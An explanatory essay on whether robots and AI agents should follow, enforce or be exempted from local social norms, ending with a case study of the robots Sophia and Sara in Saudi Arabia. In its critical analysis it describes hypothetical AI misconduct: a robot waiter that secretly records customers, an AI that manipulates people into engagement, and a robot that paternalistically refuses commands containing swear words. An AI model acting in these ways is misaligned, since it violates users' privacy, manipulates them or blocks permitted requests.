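There is good reason to doubt this, because members in the model learn from whether bystanders are willing to punish, not from how often outsiders obey. If everyone thinks the dress code doesn't apply to robots, just as it doesn't apply to dogs, people can't infer from a bareheaded robot what their neighbours would do to a bareheaded person. They would still meet one another and learn as much as before.

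Exempting AI agents from local norms works only if people can tell that the offender is a machine. In an online community, an AI agent's posts may look just like a person's. Members who see it break a rule and go unpunished will conclude that enforcement has weakened, and they may stop enforcing the rule too. Software agents in online communities therefore have a reason to follow even pointless local rules. The same reason may apply to a robot that nobody could mistake for a person, but that is still a conjecture.

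The argument that silly rules are useful as signals supports obeying them more than enforcing them. If a robot reproached every visitor who didn't cover their head, its reproaches would provide no evidence of whether the neighbours cared about the rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly worry that silly rules might lose some of their value as signals if robots learned to enforce them.

### Respect for what people have committed themselves to

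Valentini's own argument does not depend on consequences for anyone's plans or for social order. Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. People have a duty to respect one another's genuine commitments, as long as these are morally permissible. Other considerations can outweigh this duty.
2. A norm exists because enough people are committed to it, so anyone who breaks it fails to respect their commitment.
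3. People therefore have a duty to follow the norms around them, if the commitments behind those norms are genuine and permissible. Other considerations can outweigh this duty too.

A commitment here is a lasting intention that guides how someone lives, such as keeping a faith or queueing for the bus. In a later account, Valentini adds that following the norm must not be too burdensome.

She says, for example, that she would feel obliged to take off her shoes at a Hindu temple, even if they had never touched the street, out of respect for the worshippers' convictions. As an Italian living in Britain, she also felt obliged to queue for the bus because that was how the British wanted things done.

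Valentini's best evidence is a case in which nobody suffers. While a family is away from its campsite for the day, the neighbours borrow its barbecue, clean it, and put everything back. The family never notices, yet the neighbours seem to have done something slightly wrong. She thinks only the norm against using other people's things without asking can explain this. She is less confident about a driver who waits at a red light late at night with nobody in sight, since many Germans would approve and most southern Italians would see no point in waiting.

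Valentini's conditions exclude many norms. A baker need not accommodate an apprentice who refuses to serve customers from ethnic minorities, because the apprentice's commitment denies people's equal standing. A commitment isn't genuine if it results from coercion, and one test is whether people would still support the norm on reflection, without any threat of sanctions. By 2024 she also held that if people follow a rule only because each wrongly thinks the others believe in it, the norm is in a sense an illusion. Bicchieri's definition would count such a rule as a norm. The duty is stronger when a commitment matters more to people's lives, so religious observance usually counts for more than loyalty to a football team.

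In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt doubts that any such duty exists and that Valentini's conditions are informative enough. Both doubts have some merit. The neighbours at the campsite may have done wrong because owners are entitled to control their belongings, whatever anyone's convictions. Since Valentini lets readers supply their own account of what is permissible, two people can accept the whole theory and still disagree about whether a particular dress code deserves respect.

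Valentini can answer that the theory still settles the easy cases. Few people think it is wrong to take off one's shoes at a temple, and the worshippers clearly care about it. When a norm is harmless and sincerely held, respect gives a reason to comply even if predictability does not. This matters for silly rules, because the people who keep them seldom value them for any practical effect.

### The company as a guest

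A robot can't respect anyone, so the duty has to fall on the people who deploy it. Suppose a guest visits a family that takes off its shoes at the door, and he brings a wheeled robot to carry the presents. He owes it to the family both to take off his shoes and to wipe the robot's wheels. A company that puts a robot in a care home is like a guest there. It owes the residents a robot that follows their rules. If the robot breaks one, the company owes them an apology and can't use the robot's lack of manners as an excuse.

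A guest can follow a rule without agreeing with it. If a visitor to a temple removes his shoes purely out of respect for the worshippers, Valentini does not count him as a supporter of the temple's norm. A company can likewise have its robots follow a local custom without endorsing it, although people may take this as endorsement.

The comparison also suggests that hosts may sometimes ask more of a machine than of a person. Human guests have commitments of their own, which Valentini's cost condition protects. For example, a visitor's objection to covering her hair counts against her hosts' wishes. A robot has no faith, comfort or self-respect to give up, so following the norm burdens only its owner and users, and that burden may be small.

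AI agents are not always like guests, who usually come by invitation and then go home. Delivery robots may use a street's pavement without an invitation from anyone who lives there. A company with machines in a thousand towns is more like a new neighbour, who has to get on with the others but also has some say in how things are done. A guest also cannot please everyone in a household that disagrees about its own rules.

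The second premise also needs care, because people may be committed to a norm only as a rule for people. Valentini describes the German norm of using the polite "Sie" as applying to anyone who speaks German to an adult stranger. A chatbot that addresses an elderly customer with the familiar "du" seems to go against a commitment to that norm. But if the customer thinks that only people can be rude, the company using the chatbot has not disregarded anything he is committed to.

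### Norms as a target for safe AI

The last argument, from research on AI safety, is that norms look easier to learn than human values. Many researchers have hoped to build systems that learn what humans value and act on it, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values, and people are often unsure of their own. Children pick up many norms, and researchers can check whether a system follows a familiar one.

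Many norms are also prohibitions. Someone who sends a robot for biscuits expects it not to knock anyone over or track mud across a clean carpet, without having to say so. Following such prohibitions may be enough to keep a powerful system from causing a catastrophe, even if it is poor at judging what would make human life go best. Researchers could then aim to build systems that follow norms, and leave decisions about society's direction to people.

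*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* argues that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than pursue the usual aim of satisfying human preferences. Everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate and agree on these standards. Existing local norms may not meet this requirement. For example, a care home's customs may have developed without anyone asking the residents they disadvantage. Under this proposal, those customs would have to be open to negotiation before a care robot adopted them.

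Norms are a poor guide to things that no person could do, because no group has needed a rule about them. For example, a good waiter remembers what the regulars like. A robot waiter could remember every word it had heard a customer say, and infer who was ill, in debt or having an affair. This would break no norm about waiters' memories, because those norms developed among people who forget. Most groups also encourage people to be interesting company, which is safe because no person is so interesting that others can't leave. An AI system that could work out what would keep each person talking might follow this norm and still do them serious harm.

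A system that pursues a goal within a fixed list of norms makes this worse, because its most effective plan will often be one the list doesn't cover. A fixed list also goes out of date, one of the dangers that *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment (2025)* treats rules as stored results of a longer process, in which people ask what everyone affected could agree to, or what would happen if everyone did the same. When circumstances change, a system can return to that process. For instance, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer matter once the emergency is over. A robot waiter using this process would ask whether customers would agree to a permanent record of their conversations, and would probably conclude that they would not.

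Developers have reached a similar position. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)* quotes Anthropic's constitution for its models, which warns that rules can "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment can adapt to new ones. These answers are sensible, but they lose most of the advantage of aligning AI with norms. To predict what customers would agree to, a system has to know a lot about their interests and values, and following norms was supposed to avoid that problem.

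A more cautious system would not treat the absence of a norm as permission, and would ask before doing anything that no person in its position could do. This keeps the target modest, but it makes the system less useful and requires it to notice when its abilities go beyond human precedent. For familiar actions, the argument from safety is still good, since a robot that knows not to push people over while fetching something is safer than one that doesn't.

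### Fitting in as the aim

On the views discussed so far, an AI agent follows norms as a means to some other end. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account in which fitting in is itself the aim. The theory is mainly about people, and it holds that they choose what to do by asking, usually without noticing, what someone like them does in a situation like this one.

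Leibo and colleagues compare a person's brain to a language model. A model trained on human writing continues a text in the way its training makes likely. They propose that the brain does something similar with behaviour, continuing a pattern from the current situation and what the person has absorbed from the surrounding culture. Their theory doesn't need to start from individuals' preferences, as Bicchieri's definition does, or from payoffs, as the silly-rules model does. They accept that incentives influence people, but argue that people's tastes come from culture and experience.

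The theory is meant to explain five facts about norms: they depend on context, their content is largely arbitrary, people mostly follow them automatically, they can change fast, and sanctions sustain them. It distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and reason about, from implicit norms, such as the right distance to keep in conversation, which people absorb through experience and find hard to put into words. This matters for machines because no list of instructions could contain all the implicit norms of even one care home.

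An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence (2024)*, applied the idea directly to AI. If people handle daily life by continuing familiar patterns, a language model that has learned the same patterns should be able to do much the same, and success would mean behaving appropriately in each setting.

An account of how people behave doesn't show how a machine ought to behave, and fitting in with a group is good only if the group's norms are good. Valentini distinguishes the norms people accept from valid moral principles, so she can say that a slave society's rules are not morally binding. Leibo and colleagues treat even rationality as a local norm, a matter of meeting a community's standards of justification. A machine whose only aim was to fit in would have no independent standard for rejecting a cruel custom.

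Leibo and colleagues can reply that culture does not fully determine how people act, because everyone belongs to several groups at once. A nurse who objects to a ward's customs, for example, can appeal to the norms of her profession. A care robot could do the same if its designers gave it norms from beyond the home where it works. Someone would still have to decide which norms take priority, and the theory includes no rule for making that decision.

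The question "What would someone like me do?" is also hard to apply to a robot, because there may be nobody like it. What is appropriate depends on who people take the actor to be, so a judge may do things in court that a litigant may not. A care robot could model its behaviour on nurses, visitors or domestic appliances, and each comparison would give it different manners. A robot waiter's closest precedent is the human waiter who remembers the regulars, but following that precedent would lead the robot to keep a permanent record that its customers would never have agreed to.

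## Reasons to exempt AI agents from local norms

The people who deploy a robot don't have to find a human model for it to copy. For some norms they can choose an exemption, which is a deliberate decision not to hold a machine to a norm that binds people in the same setting. A robot that breaks a norm because nobody told it about the norm has made a mistake rather than acted under an exemption.

Suppose the junior staff of an office stand up whenever the director comes in, and the office buys a humanoid robot that can sit and stand. Its owner could leave it in its chair for any of three reasons:

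- Exemption by status: norms made for people never bind machines, so the robot has no rule to break.
- Exemption by function: the staff stand to show respect, and a robot has no respect to show.
- Exemption by protest: the custom humiliates the junior staff, and a machine should not help to keep it going.

### The arguments from status, function and protest

According to the argument from status, norms are demands that the members of a group make of one another, so they don't bind a machine, which is not a member. As a general rule, this exempts too much. It would let a robot push into any queue, and the experiments on blame suggest that most people are willing to judge a machine's conduct.

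A narrower version of the argument for exemption is more convincing. Many norms apply to people as women, sons, elders or believers, and a machine cannot be any of these. Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2016) argues that robots "cannot have a gender in any meaningful sense", and that designing a robot to seem male or female deceives its users. If that is right, norms for women do not apply to robots. But this does little to excuse a company that has dressed its robot as a woman, and every company still has its duties as a guest.

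The argument from function is that following a norm usually has a downside, which there is no reason to accept if nobody gets the benefit the norm exists to provide. A hospital robot that greeted everyone in a corridor in order of rank would deliver medicine late, and nobody would feel honoured by the greetings. Some breaches may even be welcome. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* cites a card-game experiment that compared cheating, insults and cursing. The cheating and insults left participants with lasting bad feelings, but the cursing amused them. A ban on swearing protects people from offence, so an exemption makes sense where nobody takes offence, but this reasoning doesn't justify letting AI agents cheat.

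The argument from protest has three premises:

1. The norm is unjust.
2. A machine that follows it helps to keep it in place.
3. A machine can break it at less cost than a person can.

The third premise is specific to machines. A junior employee who stays seated may lose a promotion, a risk that a robot doesn't face. The robotics researcher Katie Winkle has built a research programme on this idea. Digital Futures' *On The Feminist Design of Social Robots* describes its two steps as making sure that robots don't spread harmful norms, then seeing whether their design can challenge them. In Uppsala University's *Social robots can help breaking norms* (2024), Winkle gives the example of voice assistants such as Siri, which designers have traditionally made into "submissive female assistants" that answer politely however rude the user is.

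A company can't easily argue both that a robot is exempt from an office custom of standing because it is a machine and that the robot stays seated to protest the custom. If everyone agrees that the custom doesn't apply to machines, staying seated isn't a protest, because the protest works only if people think the robot might have stood up.

### Seven troubles with robots that follow norms

Much research on social robots assumes that norms describe good behaviour. The philosophers Coggins and Steinert (2023) dispute this in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*. They don't want researchers to stop building such robots. Their seven troubles are objections to quite different things.

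The first reason is that the norms an AI agent is given may reflect the biases of the people consulted. In an example adapted from Coggins and Steinert, a western European company asks people who know the service industry which norms a robot receptionist should follow. Most of them are Christian or irreligious, and they say that visitors should uncover their faces indoors. The robot politely asks everyone to do so, including Muslim women who have religious reasons to refuse. (Coggins and Steinert mention the hijab, which leaves the face bare, but the point holds for a face veil.) This is an objection only to adopting norms carelessly, since the company could have consulted more people. The harm also comes from enforcing the norm, because a robot that left its own face uncovered and let visitors dress as they liked would have insulted nobody.

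The second problem, paternalism, also concerns enforcement. A company that dislikes swearing could build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, forcing its users to follow a norm they never chose. Robots standing in for doctors or nurses could order people to lose weight. This objection doesn't apply to a robot that only avoids swearing itself.

There is some evidence that people would obey a robot. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed each of 977 Americans 20 ten-cent coins, one of which vanished every second. Participants could stop the clock at any time and keep what was left. The rule was to wait for a sign to change, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Yet 64.3% obeyed when told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 63.9% when told that another participant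 had. If people treat a robot's requests the same way, many will follow a norm it announces even when they see no point in it.

Letting users vote on a robot's norms leads to the tyranny of the majority. If 51% want the robot to follow a norm and 49% don't, nearly half the users get a robot that behaves badly by their standards. Requiring a larger majority protects old, unexamined customs such as shaking hands, which spreads germs and makes people touch strangers. Majorities have also supported far worse norms, including those behind racial segregation in the United States.

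Better surveys can't solve this problem, because an accurate survey can still report an unjust norm. The problem is therefore a reason against even careful compliance, but only with unjust norms. If a norm is merely unpopular with 49% of people, a robot exempted from it would behave badly by the standards of the other 51%.

The fourth trouble is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each wrongly believes that the others support it. Coggins and Steinert take examples from social science. Many American students disliked heavy drinking but drank because they thought their friends approved. White Americans in the 1970s overestimated how many other white people wanted strict segregation. Some parents hit their children because they feared other parents would think them weak, though most of those parents also disliked hitting.

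A robot in such a community learns the wrong thing whether it watches people or asks them openly, because they hide their views in both cases. When it then follows the norm, it adds to the false evidence that the norm is popular. People who dislike the norm also feel more alone than they need to.

Everything the robot sees is consistent with sincere support for the norm, so watching more carefully doesn't help, but asking people in private might. Coggins and Steinert suggest involving users in the design and asking whether they truly endorse a norm or only think that others expect it. A care home could also poll residents anonymously and tell them the result, which might end the norm without any robot breaking it. If private answers show that hardly anyone wants the norm, Valentini's argument from respect no longer supports it.

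The fifth problem is that people keep habits they have already rejected, because familiar habits are easier to follow. A company's staff may believe that women and men should have equal authority, yet listen less carefully to female managers. If asked to design robots, they might give a masculine voice to one that issues instructions and a feminine voice to one that helps people. If they reverse the voices, some colleagues will resent taking orders from the feminine one. Here the norm conflicts with the group's own values, so designers should ask what people think is right as well as what they are used to. An exemption is easier to defend in this case than when only outsiders object to the norm.

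The sixth problem is that norms go out of date. Within weeks in 2020, people in much of Europe stopped shaking hands and began to keep two metres apart. Office dress changed more slowly, after figures such as Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg wore casual clothes to work. When the first person breaks a dress code, nobody can tell whether this is a lapse or the start of a new custom, so a robot that updates its norms quickly will copy rudeness, and one that updates slowly will hold back change. A robot trained on children's stories may learn the manners of twenty years ago. Regular updating reduces the problem, and human newcomers face it too, so it is an argument only against following norms carelessly.

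Finally, technology changes norms by itself. More than half of the voice-assistant users in a 2019 YouGov survey said they were rude to the devices, and long-term users may start giving orders to people too. Even a nursing robot with a perfect bedside manner can't increase a patient's dose of painkillers, so patients have to remember what not to ask it and nurses have to remind those who forget. Everyone may come to accept care from a machine that doesn't care about them. These are reasons for caution about putting machines in such roles at all, but they don't justify an exemption, because a nursing robot with bad manners would change the norms of care at least as much.

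### How ten machines can tip a norm

Pluralistic ignorance gets worse if people treat machines' behaviour as evidence of what everyone does. A hypothetical example illustrates how much could then depend on a few machines.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 52 follow a norm and 48 always ignore it. Each of the 52 follows it only while at least half of those present do. If two of them stopped, the remaining 50 would be just enough to sustain the norm. If three stopped, the share would fall below half and the other 49 would stop too.

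Now ten machines arrive. If they ignore the norm, 52 out of 110 keep it, or 47%. All 52 people then give it up, even though none of them has changed their mind about its merits. Five machines ignoring it would have had the same effect. If the ten machines keep the norm instead, the share rises to 62 out of 110, or 56%. Seven people can then stop keeping the norm without causing the rest to give it up, because 55 out of 110 is exactly half.

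AI agents that follow a norm make it more durable, whether the norm is good or bad. If the norm is to wait in line, ten agents that follow it protect it from a few rude people. If the norm is that women keep quiet in meetings, the same ten agents raise from three to eight the number of people who have to break it before it collapses.

Machines have this much influence only because the norm was already close to its threshold. If 80 of the 100 people had kept it, it would have taken 61 machines to end it. People also differ in how many others must keep a norm before they will, so a real norm may lose its followers a few at a time.

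The example assumes that people give each machine as much weight as they give each person. They might instead give it less, or none.

| Weight of one machine, compared with a person | Share keeping the norm if ten machines ignore it | Result | Number of people who can lapse if ten machines keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | Norm survives | 2 |
| 0.25 | 50.7% | Norm survives | 3 |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | Norm unravels | 4 |
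| 1 | 47.3% | Norm unravels | 7 |

Ten machines that ignore the norm bring it down only if each counts for more than 0.4 of a person.

### Whether people count machines

People seem to be influenced by whether others follow a norm. In *Invisible walls* (2026), pairs of actors on busy footpaths pretended to be absorbed in each other or in some object. Pedestrians were more likely to intrude on the pair's space if the person ahead of them had just done so.

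Much may depend on whether people can tell which behaviour is the machine's. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, ran a ten-round game with groups of three people and one computer-controlled player. In each round, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by half and was divided equally among the four. Each token in the fund returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the person who gave it. Some of the 236 participants believed the fourth player was an AI, and others believed it was human.

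The label made no significant difference, and any true difference is unlikely to exceed about four tokens. Participants gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, whoever the others were. Their beliefs about how much they ought to give were also nearly the same with or without an AI in the group, although those with an AI were slightly less likely to say they had adjusted to what the group expected.

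The game is a weak test of the threshold example, however, because participants saw only the group's total and so could not have left the machine out of the count. This may also be why a machine that never gave anything did not significantly reduce what the people gave. Mutzner and colleagues think that the two other people in each group diluted the machine's influence, and they cite an earlier experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. The result is more relevant to online settings where people see only totals, such as the number of members who have signed a petition, than to a street where everyone can see which of the passers-by is a robot.

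A robot that kept a norm had little influence on people who could see it was a robot. Maeda, Brščić and Kanda (2021), in *Influencing Moral Behavior Through Mere Observation of Robot Work*, showed people videos of either a person or a robot picking up rubbish. Viewers who saw the person became less willing to drop litter, but those who saw the robot did not. Those who saw the robot also seemed to feel less guilty about littering than those who saw the person. Perhaps they thought that cleaning up was simply what the robot was for.

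Research is divided on whether people conform to robots. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) lists several studies in which adults felt no social pressure to agree with robots, and others that found such pressure in children, in people facing a group of robots, and in groups of several adults with one robot. People may also see robots as outsiders, and few people adjust their manners to match those of a group they don't belong to. According to *scammed by robots* (2025), studies of groups with several people and one robot have often found that people regard the robot as a member of another group and cooperate with it less.

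This reluctance may not last. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents repeatedly described things to one another and settled on shared expressions. People at first resisted expressions that seemed to come from an AI, but pressure to conform increasingly overcame that resistance as the agents' wording came closer to what the group usually used.

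The effect also depended on the proportion of agents in the group. When it was small, the agents adapted to the people and helped them agree. At intermediate proportions, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement broke down. At high proportions, the group agreed strongly again, but on the agents' conventions. The threshold example doesn't show this pattern because its machines never adapt. These conventions were about wording, though, which people can give up more easily than a norm they care about.

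### Robots that talk about norms

A machine can also affect a norm by what it says. If someone asks a robot to punch Sean and it asks which Sean, the question seems to imply that it is willing to punch one of them.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with 58 Americans. They first watched a harmless conversation between a man and Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. They then rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and most gave low ratings. Half then watched the man ask Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper ask whether he meant the left or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone then gave the ratings again.

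Participants who had heard the question about knocking over a computer raised their ratings of the act's acceptability by about one standard deviation more than the control group did, which is a large effect. Their estimates of how permissible Pepper thought the act was rose by about as much.

Jackson and Williams point out that the man's request might have caused the change, since anyone who asks for a computer to be knocked over may have a good reason. A later experiment in Jackson's doctoral thesis deals with this. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, describes a robot that checks each possible meaning of an order before it replies:

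1. It lists what the speaker could mean and simulates doing each of those things.
2. It sets aside any meaning that requires a forbidden or impossible action.
3. If several meanings are left, it asks the speaker to choose among them. If one is left, it says that it assumes this one and acts on it. If none is left, it explains why it can't comply.

Viewers watched a man ask the robot Pepper to steal "the cash box" when there were two. In one version Pepper asked which one he meant, and in the other it said that stealing was forbidden. Jackson reports that the new method fixes the problem. The man's request was the same in both versions, so the robot's reply must have affected viewers' ratings. But the comparison can't show whether the question weakened the norm, the refusal strengthened it, or both. Viewers gave all these ratings right after a short video, and nobody measured whether they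 later treated computers or cash boxes differently.

Winkle, Jackson and colleagues also studied deliberate norm-breaking in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, which concerns the norm that a woman, or a machine made to seem like one, should put up with abuse politely. They showed 225 students and staff at universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan a video in which a robot with a woman's appearance encourages two young people to study robotics. One of them, a young man, swears at the robot and says that girls belong in the kitchen. The robot then either declines to respond, answers that mixed teams make better robots, or calls him an idiot and says that it wouldn't want to work with him.

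Viewers found the robot more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to respond. The evidence on the insulting reply was inconclusive. These results did not depend on the viewer's country or gender. But the video did not noticeably change anyone's views on whether girls find computer science harder or should study it. An earlier version with Swedish schoolchildren had suggested that the reasoned reply might reduce boys' bias, but that effect did not appear in the later experiment, with adults.

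The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that a robot can break an unjust norm in protest without losing people's respect, and may gain some. But one short video doesn't reform the people who watch it. The greater benefit may be that the robot avoided giving its audience one more example of a woman politely accepting abuse.

### The people left behind

An exemption can insult the people whom the norm still binds. If an office robot stays seated when junior staff have to stand up, the staff may conclude that their employer shows a machine more consideration than it shows them. A similar question arose in Saudi Arabia when the humanoid robot Sophia appeared without a headscarf.

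Nobody minds that the office dog stays on the floor, so the insult must depend on more than the difference in treatment. Insult seems most likely when the machine does the same job as the staff or looks like them, and when its exemption seems to be a favour. An employer can lessen the insult by giving a reason. Few people would resent an exemption by function, such as one given because the machine can't stand up without spilling the coffee. For an exemption by status, the employer would have to tell the staff that they must stand because they are people, which is harder to say kindly.

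Defenders of exemption by protest can answer that the norm itself insults the staff, and the robot only makes the insult visible. Sometimes this is true, and visibility may help to end the custom. But the owner risks little by leaving a robot seated, while an employee who also stays seated risks a great deal. If the director takes offence, the staff will probably suffer for it. People who live under a norm should therefore have a say in whether a machine breaks it on their behalf, and a private poll, like the one for pluralistic ignorance, would be a way to ask them.

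### Who decides which norms are unjust

A developer who decides which norms deserve protest also imposes a view. Coggins and Steinert's objection to paternalism applies here as much as to a robot that polices swearing, because in both cases somebody far away has decided what is good for the users.

The study of sexist abuse shows how much such views can vary between countries. Participants chose which of four kinds of reply they thought best. Sympathy without an apology was the most popular in all three countries. In Japan, an apologetic reply came second, chosen by about 29% of men and 24% of women, and hitting back came last. In Sweden and the United States, hitting back came second, and no women chose the apology. A developer in Stockholm who used the Swedish answers as the standard for a self-respecting reply would be applying a Swedish standard to Japan. A developer who followed the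 Japanese answers would sometimes have a feminine robot apologise for being abused, which Winkle and colleagues regard as harmful in itself.

Developers can reply that they have no neutral option. A robot that follows a contested norm also takes a side, and in a community with pluralistic ignorance, it may be the side that hardly anyone privately supports. This is a good argument against the view that compliance is always the modest choice, but it does not show that the developer's judgment is better than the community's.

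Scale is another reason for developers to show restraint. Ten people who break a norm have each decided to do so and can each reconsider after talking to the neighbours, while ten robots from one company all act on a single decision until the company changes the software. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) simulates a population in which a committed minority never gives up its own convention. Given enough time, that convention always spread to everyone. The model leaves out much of what makes real norms durable, including institutions. But if machines come to influence norms as people do, a company that never reconsiders could change a town's customs without persuading anyone who lives there.

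## Contested dress norms: robots in Saudi Arabia

The Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics makes Sophia, a talking humanoid robot with a woman's face. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave Sophia citizenship, and the robot became part of an argument about how Saudi women had to dress and whose permission they needed to travel or marry.

### Sophia in Riyadh

The announcement came on 25 October at the Future Investment Initiative, a summit in Riyadh meant to attract foreign investors. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who was moderating a session on robots, told Sophia that it had received "the first Saudi citizenship for a robot" (Elouazi, 2017, *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Country to Grant Citizenship to Robot*). Sophia replied that it was honoured and proud.

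The robot has no hair, and its makers say they modelled its face on Audrey Hepburn. It wore neither a headscarf nor an abaya, the long black cloak that the Saudi dress code then required of women. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Saudi Arabia Giving a Robot Citizenship Is Firing People Up*, it talked freely with the men present, which a Saudi woman could not have done. It had no male guardian, the relative whose permission a Saudi woman needed to marry, get a passport or travel abroad.

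Saudis soon joked about this. An Arabic hashtag meaning "Sophia calls for dropping guardianship" spread on Twitter. People used it a third as often as a popular hashtag about the news, according to BBC figures cited in *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to a robot for the first time ever*. One user hoped to become Sophia one day and get her rights. Another posted a picture of a woman in a full face veil to predict how the robot would soon look.

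Other reactions were angrier. The Express Tribune's *Saudi women riled by robot with no hjiab* (2017) quotes Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi woman whose four-year-old daughter had no citizenship because the girl's father was Lebanese. She said it "hit a sore spot" that a robot had citizenship when her daughter did not. Moudi Aljohani, a Saudi feminist living in the United States, wondered whether Sophia could leave the country without a guardian's consent.

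These women wanted for themselves or their children what the robot had been given, and none of them wanted the robot covered. A critic from the Institute for Gulf Affairs, quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, did ask why Sophia wore no hijab, but he was also making a point about people, since he added that a human applicant like Sophia would have been turned down. Saudis who approved of the dress code may have been offended too, but the English-language press mostly quoted its opponents.

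### What the law required, and what the citizenship meant

Saudi Arabia's dress code for women fell between a social norm and a statute. The country had no written legal code to accompany the texts of Islamic law, but its police and judges had long enforced strict rules on women's dress (Daily Sabah, 2018). *Saudi Arabia Grants Citizenship to a Robot*, by the rights group ADHRB, mentions women being arrested or receiving death threats for breaking these rules.

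In March 2018, five months after the summit, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that Islamic law requires women to wear "decent, respectful clothing, like men". He said it does not specify a black abaya or a black head cover, and that women may decide for themselves what is decent. A senior cleric had said the month before that modesty did not require an abaya. On their reading, the police had been enforcing a custom as if it were the law, but this distinction would probably not have protected a woman facing arrest in 2017.

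The guardianship rules were more definite, because officials would not issue a woman a passport without her guardian's permission. They did not obviously apply to a machine, which does not marry and which its owners can take abroad as equipment.

The legal meaning of the citizenship is much less clear. The culture and information ministry confirmed the citizenship but did not say what benefits it carried when the German broadcaster DW asked (*Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship*). Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a Middle East specialist at Rice University, called it a public relations exercise in The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017).

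*Robot citizenship and women's rights*, a master's thesis (Fernandes, 2020), includes a 2019 interview with David Hanson, who founded the company that made the robot Sophia, and Ben Goertzel, who led the software team. Hanson said he learned of Sophia's Saudi citizenship from the news the next day. He considered rejecting it because of the country's human rights record, then decided with his team to accept it and have Sophia speak up for rights. Goertzel said that Saudi citizenship means whatever the country's leaders decide at any moment. Fernandes found no law on robot citizenship, so Sophia's seems to have been a title with no known rights or duties attached.

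Sophia's title of citizen also had little bearing on the headscarf. Foreign women in Saudi Arabia usually wore abayas too, so the dress code did not depend on citizenship. If the code covered Sophia at all, it was because the robot looked like a woman. Citizenship did make the contrast more insulting, because the state had given a machine the status it refused to Shaikh's daughter.

Hanson Robotics seems to have brought Sophia to Saudi Arabia as it usually looked, and there is no sign that anyone decided to exempt it from the dress code. The New Arab's *Sophia the 'Saudi' robot calls for women's rights* reports that Hanson later presented the robot as an advocate for women's rights in the country. When Fernandes asked Goertzel how the company planned to pursue this, he didn't know. A robot can be exempted from a dress code as a protest only if people can recognise the reason at the time,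 and Hanson gave this reason afterwards.

Hanson also guessed at the government's motives. He thought the country found it easier to take up progressive rights with a robot than with people, and that the crown prince might be working indirectly towards wider reform. He meant this as a defence, but to the women using the hashtag it would have sounded like a fair description of the problem.

### Saudi robots in Saudi dress

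Saudi Arabia was already relaxing its rules for women before the summit. A month earlier, a royal decree had promised them the right to drive, so that reform can't be credited to Sophia. Since August 2019, women aged 21 and over have been able to get a passport and travel abroad without a guardian's permission. But Rainbo's *Women’s Rights in Saudi Arabia* notes that a 2022 law still requires a male guardian to conclude a woman's marriage. *Saudi Arabia* (2026), a statement by the human rights group ALQST, describes the laws and practices behind guardianship as largely intact.

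Dress has loosened as well. One of the news articles that Fernandes collected, from September 2019, is about Saudi women who had given up the abaya. By September 2026, *Reviving tradition* (Hussain, 2026) was describing young Saudis who combine regional embroidery and jewellery with contemporary clothes as a matter of personal style and national identity.

By contrast, the Saudi robot Sara wore a headscarf when it greeted visitors in February 2023 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. When a visitor asked what it was wearing, it answered in Saudi dialect that these were traditional clothes reflecting the country's heritage and culture (Alabanza, 2023, *Sara, Saudi Arabia's first interactive robot, speaks local dialects*). By 2024 Sara also wore an abaya, although the crown prince had said in 2018 that the law specified neither garment.

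Sara's makers presumably chose its clothes. QSS, a robotics company in Riyadh, built the robot with the state body Digital Saudi and help from Zorabots, a Belgian firm. IoT World Today's *Saudi Arabia Updates Humanoid Robot to ‘Reflect National Values’* reports that a government commission approved Sara as a "Made in Saudi" product. That approval does not show that officials chose the robot's headscarf, but a company making a national showpiece had good reason to pick clothes that officials would like.

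Elie Metri, the head of QSS, described the company's robot Sara in an interview reprinted in Pulse Uganda's *Saudi Arabia's first humanoid robot knows not to talk about sex* (2024). He said Sara "knows that she's a girl", is 25 years old and wears Saudi clothing. The company also limited what the robot could discuss.

In March 2024 QSS presented a male counterpart, Muhammad, in a white robe and red headdress. The event's organisers called it the first Saudi robot "in the form of a man", according to VIVA's *A Male Humanoid Robot Unveiled in Saudi Arabia, Ends Unexpectedly*. While the television reporter Rawya Kassem stood in front of the robot, its hand moved towards her backside. In a video of the moment that spread, she responds with a stern look and a raised palm.

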